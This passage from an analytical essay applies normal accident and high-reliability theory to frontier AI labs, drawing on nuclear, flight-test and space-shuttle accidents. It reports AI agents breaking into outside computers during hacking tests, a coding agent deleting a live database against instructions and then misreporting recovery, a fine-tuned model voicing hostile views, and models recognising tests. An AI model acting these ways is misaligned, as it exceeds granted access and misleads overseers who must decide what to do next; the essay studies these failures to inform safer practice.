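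Relying on shared assumptions works well when the assumptions are correct. The operators at Three Mile Island shared an assumption about the danger of overfilling the tank, and it led them all to make the same mistake.

La Porte valued normal accident theory's case studies as a way to counter the naive views of decision-makers who are only nominally responsible for operating the systems they direct. When Sagan set the theory against high-reliability theory, La Porte objected that the Berkeley group had never promised that good organization would prevent every accident.

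Another reply is that accidents are inevitable, but it matters how long they take to happen. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year. Over 40 years, the chance of at least one serious accident is about 0.4 percent at that reactor and about 33 percent across a fleet of 100 like it. Shrivastava and colleagues, whose work Williams and Yampolskiy follow here, call inevitability "immaterial for practical purposes" if the expected time until an accident is much longer than the system's working life.

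They then reconcile the theories by applying them to different periods. High-reliability theory describes the years in which culture and procedures work. Gradually, staff adapt the procedures to work more efficiently, and practice drifts away from the written rules. If an emergency then requires close coordination, people can no longer manage it, and a normal accident follows. Marais (2005), in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis*, argues that one reason for the drift is that organizations measure performance in the short term but observe safety only indirectly, over the long term.

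The reconciliation adds to the theory's hindsight problem, because after any accident someone can say the organization had already stopped being highly reliable. The arithmetic also depends on the yearly chance of an accident staying roughly constant, which a lab that keeps releasing more capable models cannot assume.

### Coupling as a design choice

Leveson and colleagues thought that both camps had misdescribed the systems they studied. Perrow charted industries by complexity and coupling. If the chart predicted danger, the industries in the complex, tightly coupled corner would have the worst records. That corner includes nuclear weapons, none of which has ever detonated by accident, and commercial aircraft, which have a remarkably low accident rate. Mining, which Perrow rated fairly low, has historically been very dangerous. Leveson and colleagues also cite chemical plants as a dangerous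 form of manufacturing that the chart missed, which is unfair to Perrow, who had placed them in the complex, tightly coupled corner.

Perrow admitted in a note that he might have inferred a system's coupling and complexity from a rough idea of how often it had accidents. For example, if air traffic control had few accidents, he might have concluded that it could not be very complex or tightly coupled, and then looked for evidence of that. He thought he could avoid this possible circularity only by testing the scheme on new systems and with stricter concepts.

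Leveson and colleagues wanted to classify systems by their actual design, because engineers largely decide how tightly a system is coupled. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled. The designers divided the airspace into sectors that hardly affect one another, limited what happens when an aircraft passes between sectors, and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake before it matters. An aircraft carrier in peacetime has similar slack, since it can delay planes or send them elsewhere.

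This removes much of the Berkeley group's evidence against Perrow, because his theory predicts good records in loosely coupled systems. La Porte and Consolini themselves wrote that people in these organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which hardly describes an interactively complex system. Dulac and colleagues also question the good records, saying that the accident rate in carrier landings is higher than in many other high-risk activities.

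Their point about design also undercuts Perrow's pessimism. He argued that safeguards add complexity, but he was thinking of redundancy, such as a backup pump. Engineers can also replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, simplify the design, or make plugs that fit only the correct socket, all without making the system more complex. They also don't have to foresee every accident. A shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without listing all the ways a ship might sink. But even good backups have limits, because some accidents happen when every part works as its designers intended.

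Loose coupling usually makes a system less efficient, so Perrow's defenders can reply that organizations under pressure will keep choosing tighter designs. Sagan's evidence gives them some support. But those organizations could choose differently, so this is a weaker claim than that accidents are inevitable.

Leveson and colleagues found no way to settle the debate as the two camps had framed it. They asked whether a plane crash proves Perrow right, or a long decline in crashes proves the Berkeley group right. Perrow set no date by which an accident has to happen, so a decade without one does not refute him. The Berkeley group's claim is similarly hard to refute because, as Hopkins complained, it sets no threshold for high reliability. Even Sagan's close calls could show either that the nuclear forces were lucky or that their defenses were robust.

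### Five activities at an AI lab

Perrow considered organizations that resemble AI labs, namely universities and research and development firms. He wrote that they are complex systems but do not necessarily have catastrophic potential, and he classed them as loosely coupled. A failed experiment in one laboratory rarely ruins work in another, and a late result does little harm. Whether a frontier lab is also loosely coupled depends on what it is doing, so it makes sense to classify its activities separately.

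| Activity | Interactive complexity | Coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | Moderate | Loose |
| Reinforcement learning with tool-using agents | High | Loose in a sealed environment, tight with access to outside systems |
| Large-scale internal use of agents | High | Tight, unless the lab slows or confines the agents |
| Public release that the lab can withdraw | High | Moderate, and tighter as customers come to depend on it |
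| Published weights | High, and mostly out of the lab's sight | Loose between copies, but with no way back |

A pretraining run still fits Perrow's picture of research. Meta reported that the training of its largest Llama 3 model, in 2024, was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, mostly because of hardware. The run spent over 90 percent of the time on useful work because the software regularly saved its progress and could restart from the last good copy. A reactor operator could not treat about eight faults a day as routine. The model's inner workings are obscure throughout, but while it is only learning to predict text, it is not acting on anything. Its dangers matter later, when people give it tasks.

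Reinforcement learning with agents is different because the model is already running code and may reach its goal by routes through the software that no engineer planned. In a sealed environment, the worst it can do is wreck a disposable copy. If the environment is connected to the internet, each action may affect someone else's computer almost immediately, and stopping the run will not undo it. The 2026 break-ins happened during tests of hacking skill, which are about as tightly coupled as anything a lab does once the model can reach outside systems.

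Inside the company, agents work on the code, data and computing systems that everyone else uses. *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* points out that AI agents can make thousands of changes in the time a person takes to make one. Version control provides some slack by letting engineers restore earlier code, but some changes cannot be reversed, and agents may report their changes inaccurately. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to make no changes. It then wrongly reported that he could not restore the data. Like the light on the panel at Three Mile Island, the agent's report misled the person who had to decide what to do next. A lab's agents may also be copies of one model and share its flaws.

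A lab has some slack before it releases a model to the public. Mint's *How to stop doomscrolling about AI* mentions that Anthropic delayed its next model to make it safer and more secure, and such a delay is a sign of loose coupling. The slack shrinks after release. *Normal accidents, artificial life, and meaningful human control* describes AI models as complex but, until recently, not closely tied to other systems. It says this changed when OpenAI began supporting plug-ins, which connect a chatbot to outside services. Withdrawing a model also causes trouble once customers build products on it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company quickly brought the old model back for paying customers.

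Leveson and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty with landings. La Porte and Consolini stressed that the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can abort a landing. This is safe because the sky around a carrier is usually fairly empty, so the aircraft can go around again. At busy airports, pilots who aborted landings have come too close to aircraft taking off on another runway. An engineer who halts a pretraining run is like the sailor, in that stopping is usually safe. An engineer who switches off a model that hospitals or power companies use every hour may create a second problem, and would need to know a good deal about those customers to judge the risk.

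Published weights do not fit neatly on Perrow's chart. The copies are independent, so a failure in one does not set off a failure in another, and by that measure the coupling is loose. The lab can also take as long as it likes before publishing. But people can modify the model and connect it to tools the lab doesn't know about, and if a serious flaw turns up, the lab cannot shut down the copies. Perrow's two dimensions describe how an accident spreads through a system that someone is still operating, whereas the lab no longer operates the model once others have downloaded it.

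Some of these placements are debatable, and Perrow's warning about circularity applies to them. Anyone who remembers the break-ins of 2026 will be inclined to call agents tightly coupled because of them. A lab could guard against this by measuring, before anything goes wrong, how long staff take to stop each activity and which of its effects they could not reverse. The designers of air traffic control loosened its coupling, and a lab could loosen its own by dividing its computers into separate sections, giving each agent access to only one, and holding large changes until someone has checked them. These restrictions would slow the agents down, and labs use agents largely for their speed.

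### Nuclear lessons for AI companies

Williams and Yampolskiy expected normal accidents to increase as designers made AI components more complex and gave them broader roles, because operators would understand the systems less well. They thought tools that explain an AI system's behavior were worth adding, but warned that an AI that gives a misleading explanation is harder to fix than one that reports only that it has malfunctioned. They cited the conflicting gauges at Three Mile Island as an example. Their 2021 claim that AI could do harm only through power that people had put directly in its control is now out of date, because agents have since broken into computers that nobody gave them access to.

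*Normal accidents, artificial life, and meaningful human control* applies the theory more loosely, treating the billions or trillions of parameters in a language model as a sign of its complexity. Perrow was interested in whether parts interact in unexpected ways, and a large number of parts does not establish that. The abilities that labs discover only after training a model are better evidence of this.

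In October 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) reported that a former safety lead at the company wanted releases to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". Perrow would have doubted that the extra layers would help, particularly if each were another AI model watching the others. The time-consuming planning is easier to defend on his terms, because it gives people time to understand an interaction before it does damage.

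The business scholar Akhil Bhardwaj took a more hopeful lesson from Three Mile Island in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (Live Science). He traces the accident to badly designed instruments and alarms and to poor emergency training, all of which a company can fix. His model for AI firms is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American nuclear industry set up in December 1979. A member of the institute's advisory board made a similar case in *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). He wrote that experts from each company inspect the others' plants and that this had made the industry both safer and more profitable.

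Perrow would have expected a plant with better instruments and training to fail eventually through some other combination of faults. No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, as Bhardwaj would hope. But the country has run roughly 100 reactors for 47 years. Even if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a meltdown every year, there would be a better than even chance of no meltdown in that time.

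## Whether the theory covers research and development

Most American reactors follow a few long-established designs, and their operators do much the same work each year, while a frontier AI lab keeps building new systems. Schulman (2021), a core member of the Berkeley group, wrote that high-reliability organizations "are not experimental or R&D organizations", which puts such a lab outside the theory. He was not discussing AI, and the doubtful cases he named were mental hospitals, emergency services and the Navy SEALs, but a frontier lab fits his description at least as well as they do.

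### The case for leaving labs out

La Porte and Consolini saw nearly complete technical knowledge at the Berkeley sites, although people there still feared being lulled into thinking they had prepared for every contingency. Schulman explains that staff know which controls change the state of the system because the physics is settled and the operating experience is long. A grid dispatcher can order a power station to produce more, send electricity by another route or adjust the voltage, and knows roughly what each action will do. This knowledge matters because it lets staff agree on what correct operation looks like and whether a particular decision was an error.

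High-reliability organizations can also work backward from a disaster to the conditions that tend to come before it, which Schulman calls precursors. These include high temperatures and failed sensors, but also noisy control rooms and departments that have stopped trusting each other. Staff keep operations away from these conditions and would rather stop too often than too late. A controller saying "I find myself in unstudied conditions" can be enough to close a sector of airspace.

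All this assumes agreement about which disasters matter. Schulman and Emory Roe, who studied the managers of California's electricity grid, use the term "precluded event" for something an organization commits to never allowing. Roberts, summarizing their work, gives a release of radioactive material as an example. She contrasts precluded events with foreseeable errors, which an organization should avoid, and with power cuts, which it cannot escape and tries to recover from quickly. Schulman and Roe mean "never" literally. An estimate of one major flood per century may still be right if two such floods occur in consecutive years, but nobody could run a reactor on that reasoning. The public also dreads precluded events so consistently that it will pay for prevention, support strict regulation and let a plant shut down when conditions look unsafe.

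Demand on high-reliability organizations is fairly steady, and their staff follow elaborate procedures that they have refined over thousands of repetitions. Steady demand and practiced procedures help keep their results consistent.

A lab has almost none of this for its newest model. Its engineers can't turn down one dangerous ability without affecting others. Nobody has written procedures based on experience operating the model, because nobody has that experience yet. Applied literally, the controller's rule would halt the lab permanently, since the lab is trying to reach unstudied conditions. Schulman adds that people judge research organizations by their final success, however many failures came first, but consider a high-reliability organization successful only until its next failure.

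If the Berkeley sites' record depended on settled technology, it gives no reason to expect a similar record from a lab. Dulac and colleagues also conclude that the Berkeley findings have limited use for complex, high-risk systems. But the argument does not show that a lab must be unreliable, because an organization might manage an unsettled technology well by some other means. It also does not apply to the lab's more repetitive work, such as running servers and guarding model weights.

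### Events a lab could promise never to allow

The premise about agreed goals is only partly true of labs. Schulman's precluded events are manageable because hardly anyone disputes that the organization should prevent them, and everyone would know at once if one happened.

The theft of a model's weights would come close to meeting both tests if the lab's security staff noticed it. So would an agent escaping its test network. Almost everyone also wants to stop a model from helping someone design a biological weapon, but the lab might not learn that a model had done so for months, if ever.

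Harms that build up person by person are even harder to treat as precluded events. Schulman gives the example of COVID-19. Thousands of people were going to die whatever health agencies did, the deaths came one at a time, and nobody could say how many would count as a failure. A lab whose chatbot worsens some users' mental health has the same problem. A lab could adopt a short list of precluded events, but the list would leave out some of the harms people worry about most.

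### How settled the Berkeley sites were

Aircraft carriers seem less stable than the argument requires. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts report in Part 2 of their article on flight operations that almost the entire crew changes about every forty months. No two ships work in quite the same way, and probably nobody in the Navy knows every task involved in getting aircraft safely into the air.

Researchers who studied Navy flight operations describe the flight manuals as "the book of historical errors". The manuals forbid actions that have ended badly before, but give little guidance on doing the job well, which the crew has to learn at sea. Young officers arrive with new ideas and older chiefs defend the existing way, so even standard procedures keep getting re-examined. The researchers came to think crew turnover helped, because people in stable, unchallenging jobs relax.

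The carrier's crew, though, keeps revising how people work together, while the aircraft behave much the same from day to day. Rochlin and colleagues also found that long-serving petty officers carry knowledge from one crew to the next as they move among similar ships. A new AI model has no such close equivalents, only predecessors that may differ from it in the respects that matter.

Organizations acquire a well-understood technical core over time, and the Navy acquired part of its own through the trial-and-error learning that its carrier crews now try to avoid. According to Flight Safety Australia, the Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. It had many more aircraft in 1954, so the accident rate fell less than those totals suggest, but the improvement is still very large. By the time the Berkeley researchers arrived in the 1980s, the Navy's manuals already included lessons from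 decades of crashes.

*The Resilient Organization* (Boin and van Eeten, 2013) describes how operators had to work far outside their plans when California's new electricity market broke down in 2000 and 2001. The state's grid operator normally arranged about 99 percent of supply in advance, but one morning it had 32,000 megawatts scheduled against a forecast demand of 42,000. Staff brought analysts into the control room and adapted planning software for live use. They also illegally told power companies, off the record, how close the grid was to collapse. Blackouts over the whole crisis were comparable to those of earlier years, which some operators put down to luck.

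Although the market was behaving in a new way, electricity still behaved as it always had. Supply had to match demand from moment to moment, and the operators could improvise because their instruments showed whether each change was keeping the two in balance. Reliable organizations can evidently cope with a lot of change in their staff, procedures and surroundings, but neither the carriers nor the grid had a core technology whose behavior was unknown.

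### Young software firms

In *Structuring for High Reliability* (2003), Timothy Vogus and Theresa Welbourne looked for the habits of high reliability in companies that make new things, studying 184 software firms that went public in the mid-1990s. They reasoned that certain personnel practices would encourage these habits. Skilled temporary workers would bring in other interpretations of a problem, good employee relations would help people notice what was going on around them, and training would help them recover from surprises. Firms with these practices tended to be more innovative and to do better on the stock market.

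The result partly answers the worry that such habits stifle invention. The study mostly used personnel practices as a proxy for the habits, and it measured success by new products and a higher share price. Hardly any of these firms could have caused a disaster, so the study cannot show whether the habits prevent disasters.

### Experimental flight test

Test pilots are closer to frontier labs, because they fly aircraft at speeds and heights where nobody is sure how the machine will behave. In 1947 Chuck Yeager approached the speed of sound, Mach 1, in the rocket-powered Bell X-1, flying a little faster each time. When his instruments showed about Mach 0.94, the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that raises and lowers the nose, stopped having any effect. He shut down the engine and landed. The engineers concluded that a shock wave had formed at the hinge, and suggested tilting the whole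 tailplane instead, which the X-1's designers had made possible. On October 14 Yeager tried this at several lower speeds as he accelerated, found that it worked, and passed Mach 1.

Flutter testing uses a more exact stop rule. Flutter is a vibration that draws energy from the airflow and can tear off a wing within seconds. The pilot holds a steady speed while the aircraft is shaken slightly, and engineers measure the damping, which is how quickly the shaking dies away. They stop if the damping drops below a limit they set beforehand. Otherwise, they repeat the test at a slightly higher speed. A long-standing US military standard also requires a 15 percent margin between an aircraft's top permitted speed and the speed at which flutter begins.

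Michael Kehoe's 1995 NASA history traces the method to a German engineer in 1935. Manufacturers used it successfully until a Junkers airliner fluttered and crashed during tests in 1938. Kehoe warned that even with modern instruments, an aircraft can go from stable to unstable within a few knots, and that readings at lower speeds do not reliably predict when this will happen. The method works when damping declines gradually, but if damping drops suddenly, even a small increase in speed can be too large.

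The X-15 rocket plane gives some idea of what careful steps achieve overall. It flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968, reached Mach 6.7 and killed one pilot, Michael Adams, in 1967. His last flight peaked at about 266,000 feet, well below heights the program had already reached, so he did not die at the frontier. One death in 199 flights was a good result for a research aircraft and would close an airline within days. (NASA later had trouble deciding which kind of aircraft the space shuttle was.)

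### Criticality experiments

Nuclear weapons scientists had a better warning signal than test pilots, and some of them still died. Their experiments measured how close a quantity of plutonium or uranium was to sustaining a chain reaction. If each fission causes *k* further fissions on average, and the experimenters place a steady source of neutrons in the material, the total activity is proportional to 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *k*). The source is therefore multiplied tenfold when *k* is 0.9 and a hundredfold when it is 0.99. Experimenters can plot one divided by the neutron count as they add material and extend the line to zero to estimate how much more they can add before the chain reaction sustains itself. A common rule is to add no more than half of that amount at a time.

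On August 21, 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking metal bricks around a plutonium core at Los Alamos to reflect neutrons back into it. He saw from his counters that the next brick would be too much and began to take it away, but dropped it onto the stack. He died 25 days later. The following May, Louis Slotin was lowering a beryllium shell over the same core when the screwdriver he was using to keep it from closing slipped. He knocked the shell off almost at once, but the burst of radiation was already over, and he died nine days later.

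Both men understood the hazard and could measure how near it was. But they had set up the work so that one slip would cross the limit while they stood within arm's reach. After Slotin's death, Los Alamos stopped doing these experiments by hand. Its staff built machines to bring the pieces together and operated them from a control room about a quarter of a mile away.

Accidents continued. In February 1957 a burst badly damaged one of these machines, called Godiva, but injured nobody. People who still worked by hand could still die, as an experimenter at the Russian weapons center in Sarov did in 1997. Distance made people no better at avoiding mistakes, but it meant that a mistake damaged equipment instead of harming the person who made it.

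### Training the next, larger model

Suppose a lab plans a model with ten times as many parameters as its last one, trained on ten times as much text. Its engineers can predict one property of the new model quite accurately. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of text, and Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) fitted a formula to it from many smaller training runs:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

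N is the number of parameters and D the number of text fragments. For Chinchilla, the model introduced with the formula, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion fragments, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94. With ten times as many of both, it gives about 1.81. Roughly speaking, the probability that the model assigns to the correct next fragment rises from 14 to 16 percent. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used no more than a ten-thousandth of the computation.

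But nobody can tell from a figure of 16 percent whether the model will be able to break into a server. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected abilities that were absent in smaller models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers had scored the tests. Steady improvement at each step of a task can sharply raise the chance of completing the whole task. Suppose a break-in takes 20 steps, and the model has the same chance of getting each one right, independent of the others. At 80 percent per step, the whole attack succeeds about 1 percent of the time. At 90 percent it succeeds 12 percent of the time, and at 98 percent, 67 percent of the time.

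If a lab's testers score the separate steps of a task, they may get early warning that a model is close to completing the whole task, much as engineers in a flutter test use damping measurements to tell when an aircraft is nearing the speed at which it will flutter. But the testers have to know what the steps are, and the model might find a shorter route.

Other properties have come as a surprise. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model a little further on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the model then gave disturbing answers about 20 percent of the time, saying for instance that AI should enslave humans. Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a list of possible results, and those researchers found the real one highly surprising. By the time *Nature* published the work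 in January 2026, another group had reproduced the effect in a very small model, with only half a billion parameters. A lab might have found the effect long before with a small experiment, if anyone had thought to try it.

Labs do take trial steps, but mostly to avoid wasting expensive training runs. In a public discussion in April 2025, members of the team that trained OpenAI's GPT-4.5 described doing large practice runs beforehand. They said they almost always start a big run with problems unresolved and work on them as it goes. That is reasonable when the main concern is a wasted run, as it was for them, but it would be unacceptable in flight testing.

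A step designed to catch danger would look more like one in Anthropic's original scaling policy of September 2023. The company committed to testing for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training computation that accounts for better methods, even in the middle of a run. It aimed to set the tests to give a warning at about one-sixth of the computation needed to reach the dangerous level. In the worst case, a model just short of that point at one check would have about two-thirds of the dangerous amount by the next, so the warning would still come in time. If the safeguards for the next level were not ready, the company was to pause. It has since rewritten the policy.

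The arithmetic holds only if ability grows steadily with computation. Reinforcement learning and better tools can add a lot of ability with relatively little computation, so the lab also needs to retest after each such change. The tests must also be good enough to detect the ability. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give serious help to someone making biological or similar weapons, though it had not shown that the model could. A reactor operator who couldn't tell whether the plant was in a safe state would shut it down. Anthropic also assumed the model might be dangerous, but released it with the added safeguards.

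Testing in small steps can also help between training and release. In 2025 Anthropic researchers estimated how likely a model was to give a harmful response to each prompt in a small set. The highest probability rose predictably as they added prompts, which let them forecast the worst cases among up to a thousand times as many. This is useful for behavior the researchers have already named, if the model behaves the same way during the test as afterward. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review by experts from many countries, warned in February 2026 that models had become more likely to recognize when they were being tested, a problem that engineers testing an aircraft wing do not have.

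When testing hacking skill, a lab could follow the weapons scientists quite closely. It could start an agent on old, well-known flaws in machines with no outside connection, then move to harder targets one at a time. It would stop if the agent succeeded more often than forecast or touched anything outside the exercise, and would not resume until staff could explain why. In the 2026 break-ins, the labs knew which hazard they were exploring but had not isolated the experiment well enough from everyone else.

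That distance disappears once the lab connects the model to the internet or releases it. From then on, small steps help only with dangers that appear at a scale where the lab can still stop. They would not help with a model that behaves well in every test but badly in use, or with an ability that nobody thought to test for before someone used it.

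## NASA human spaceflight as a test case

NASA flew 135 space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2011 and lost two shuttles, each with its crew of seven. Challenger broke apart during launch in January 1986, and Columbia broke apart during its return to Earth in February 2003. The shuttle program is the closest thing there has been to a trial of high-reliability theory at a technological frontier. Able engineers ran a new kind of machine under close public scrutiny, and after the second accident an official board used the theory to evaluate NASA.

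### Challenger and the O-rings

The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters came from the factory in segments, which workers joined together at the launch site. A pair of rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each joint against the burning gas inside. Under the design, the gas was never supposed to damage the rings, but on the second flight, in November 1981, it burned away part of one.

Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, estimated the most rubber the gas was likely to remove, tested a ring with more than that cut away, and found that it still sealed. They also had the other ring as a backup, and they decided to keep flying.

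The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who wrote a book on the Challenger decision, describes the next four years as a case of the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually came to treat erosion as normal although the design did not allow it. Her account appears in *NASA Cultures* (Vaughan, Brown and La Porte, 2006), part of a history published by NASA. Each time erosion appeared, engineers analyzed it, calculated a safety margin and presented the result at a formal review. But once they had accepted some erosion, they judged each new case against the previous one instead of the design, and every safe return made their judgment look sound.

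The evidence also arrived in a misleading order. A flight with damage might be followed by one without, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Some of the worst damage occurred on a January 1985 launch in unusually cold weather, which nobody expected to happen again. Eventually erosion was so common that it seemed normal for the boosters. Officials even claimed a safety factor of three because the gas had burned only a third of the way through a ring. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected that the design called for no erosion at all, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

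Some of Thiokol's engineers did become alarmed, and in July 1985 one of them, Roger Boisjoly, warned his managers in writing that a joint failure could kill the crew. On the evening of January 27, 1986, with freezing weather forecast for the next morning, 34 people at three sites discussed by telephone whether to launch. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the joints were at least 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the lowest joint temperature of any previous launch. NASA managers attacked the recommendation, pointing out that gas had also leaked past a ring on a 75-degree day and that a new temperature limit would disrupt the whole launch schedule.

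Thiokol asked for a break in the call. During the break, a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then returned to the call and recommended launching. The engineers who had objected did not speak up again, and nobody had told NASA's safety staff about the call. The next morning, Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff.

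Engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but Vaughan points out that on the night before the Challenger launch, managers expected them to prove it was unsafe. Better evidence was available, but the engineers had looked mainly at flights with damaged O-rings. When the Rogers Commission included all the flights, it found damage on all four launches with joints below 65 degrees Fahrenheit and on only three of the 20 warmer ones.

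### Two estimates of the risk

Feynman also asked how likely NASA was to lose the shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers told him about 1 in 100, and NASA management said about 1 in 100,000. He noted that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. A range safety officer, who planned for rockets going off course, had counted 121 failures in about 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or roughly 1 in 24. He thought better technology and special care might reduce that to 1 in 100.

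Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. If the engineers' estimate of a 1 in 100 risk per flight was right, the chance of the first 24 flights all succeeding was still about 79 percent, so those successes gave NASA hardly any reason to prefer the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. The 87 successful flights between Challenger and Columbia were not much stronger evidence, since a 1 in 100 risk would produce a run that long about 42 percent of the time. Over all 135 flights, the chance of losing at least two orbiters was about 39 percent on the engineers' estimate and about one in a million on the managers'.

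According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, NASA relied on good design to make its vehicles reliable and largely avoided calculating the odds of failure. The magazine recommended, among other things, more use of such calculations and some launch rules that nobody could waive. NASA adopted the calculations after Challenger. Near the end of the shuttle program, it applied them to the early flights and put the risk at around 1 in 10, much higher than the engineers had told Feynman.

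### Columbia and the foam

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the booster joint, brought astronauts into management and set up a safety office at headquarters. The commission that investigated the accident had wanted this office to have direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. Instead, each field center kept its own safety staff, whose funding still came from the programs they were supposed to check. Congress's auditors criticized this arrangement in 1990. *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions* describes how NASA later deliberately dismantled much of its traditional reliability engineering under a "faster, better, cheaper" policy. In 1999 a review team warned that the shuttle program was using its past success to justify taking more risk.

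By then, the agency had also seen 18 years of launches in which insulating foam regularly came off the shuttle's external fuel tank and hit the orbiter, which the design did not allow either. But NASA had planned from the start to replace some of the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles after every flight, so when foam damaged tiles on the first mission, engineers treated it as a maintenance issue. Vaughan thinks this may explain why there was no trail of worried memos about foam, as there was about the O-rings.

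In October 2002 a large piece of foam from the space shuttle's external tank hit one of the boosters. Managers cleared the next flight by repeating earlier arguments that foam strikes were harmless. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that they did not discuss the October strike at the review for Columbia's flight. About 80 seconds after Columbia lifted off on January 16, 2003, foam from the same part of the tank struck its left wing.

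Engineers saw the foam strike on film the next day. Boeing's staff estimated the damage with Crater, a program based on an Apollo-era formula that engineers had checked against small pieces of foam and ice. They thought this piece was 640 times larger than those in the program's data, though the true figure was probably about 400. Crater predicted that the foam had gone through the tiles, but the engineers discounted the result because they knew the program usually overestimated damage. They were also new to the work, which Boeing had just moved from California to Houston. NASA had predicted in October that the move would increase the risk to shuttle flights, but nobody called the experienced team in California.

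The engineers assessing the foam strike wanted photographs of the wing, taken from the ground or by satellite. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the pictures that could have shown it. Their 40-minute briefing became a three-minute item at the mission managers' meeting. One slide had a reassuring headline and showed only at the bottom that the foam was far outside the range of the test data. Worried emails between engineers at two NASA centers never reached the managers. A few engineers worked after hours to simulate a landing with burst tires.

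Several managers believed, without having studied the question, that nothing could be done about a damaged wing. Investigators later concluded that a rescue by another shuttle, already being prepared for its own flight, would have been difficult but feasible. On February 1, hot gas entered a hole in the wing during Columbia's return and destroyed the orbiter.

### Telling a bad anomaly from a harmless one

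The normalization of deviance is a persuasive account of how competent people reached a fatal decision, but it is less useful as a warning. The shuttle had unexpected problems on every flight, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted 3,233 official waivers for parts whose failure could destroy the orbiter and kill the crew. Nearly all of the problems that NASA accepted did no harm. An agency that refused to fly with any of them would never have flown, and the two that led to the loss of Challenger and Columbia are easy to identify in hindsight.

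NASA could also stop flying when the danger was obvious. Vaughan mentions that it grounded the fleet to repair cracked fuel ducts. Foam loss and O-ring erosion were harder cases because the shuttle seemed to tolerate them. A practical test would be whether engineers could explain an anomaly or had only seen it do no harm so far. Both problems should have stood out on that test, since nobody could say why the foam came off or when the next large piece would.

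The Board agreed with Vaughan that the two accidents had the same organizational causes. Its agreement is weaker support for her view than an independent finding would be because, by her own account, she testified to the Board, joined its staff and wrote a chapter of its report.

### What the Board took from the theory

The Board consulted Roberts and Weick from the Berkeley project and read Perrow and Sagan. It decided that neither high-reliability theory nor normal accident theory fully explained the accident. It adopted normal accident theory's warning that extra layers of protection add complexity. But it did not want NASA to believe that accidents were inevitable, since managers might then accept risks they could remove. It called high-reliability theory "extremely useful in describing the culture that should exist" in human spaceflight.

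It then picked three organizations for NASA to learn from.

- Naval Reactors runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion. It had more than 5,500 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. Its director serves at least eight years, and if nobody disagrees with a decision, managers are responsible for finding the objections themselves. It had taught more than 5,000 of its people about the Challenger accident. NASA, the Board noted, had not made its own accidents part of the training of new engineers.
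- SUBSAFE certifies that submarines can keep out seawater and recover from flooding. The Navy started it two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. Managers cannot adjust its requirements without permission from a separate technical organization.
- The Aerospace Corporation is a nonprofit that checks Air Force rockets before launch and sends a formal letter when it finds one ready. It has no responsibility for cost or schedule.

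In each case, the people who set and waive the technical rules do not answer to those trying to meet a deadline. The Board's three main organizational recommendations followed from this separation. NASA should create an independent engineering authority, funded by headquarters, that alone could waive technical requirements and would decide what counted as an anomaly. The headquarters safety office should control the shuttle's safety staff and have its own budget. The office responsible for how the shuttle's parts worked together should also cover the orbiter, which it had left to others. Because the foam came from the tank and hit the orbiter, no one had been clearly responsible for the problem.

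The recommendations were sensible, but the models give them uneven support. The Board was asking a frontier program to copy two programs that were not at the frontier and one organization that did not have a high-reliability record. The Navy's two programs work with reactors and hulls whose behavior engineers know very well. The Aerospace Corporation is closer to NASA's situation, and the Board reported that rockets the corporation had checked failed 2.9 percent of the time, against 14.6 percent for commercial launches. The checking may not account for the whole gap, because the rockets and customers may have differed in other ways. Even 2.9 percent is about one failure in every 34 launches, a higher rate than the shuttle's two losses in 113 flights, though the two rates are not strictly comparable because a rocket can also fail by leaving a satellite in the wrong orbit.

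The Board also described high-reliability theory as the idea that a system will be safe if each of its components is reliable. The Berkeley researchers had instead argued that people can keep a hazardous system safe by catching the errors that its parts and staff inevitably produce.

### Whether NASA could ever have qualified

In *Assessing NASA's Safety Culture*, Boin and Schulman (2008) argued that the Board had misread the research and misapplied it. They held that NASA's human spaceflight programs had never been a high-reliability organization and could not be one. Schulman had been part of the Berkeley group, so the objection came partly from one of the theory's own researchers.

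NASA would not meet Schulman's conditions for high-reliability organizations. A space program deliberately operates in conditions that no one has studied, and NASA could not launch crews while guaranteeing that it would never lose one. Its budget also depended on continuing to fly, which made it harder to stop whenever someone had doubts.

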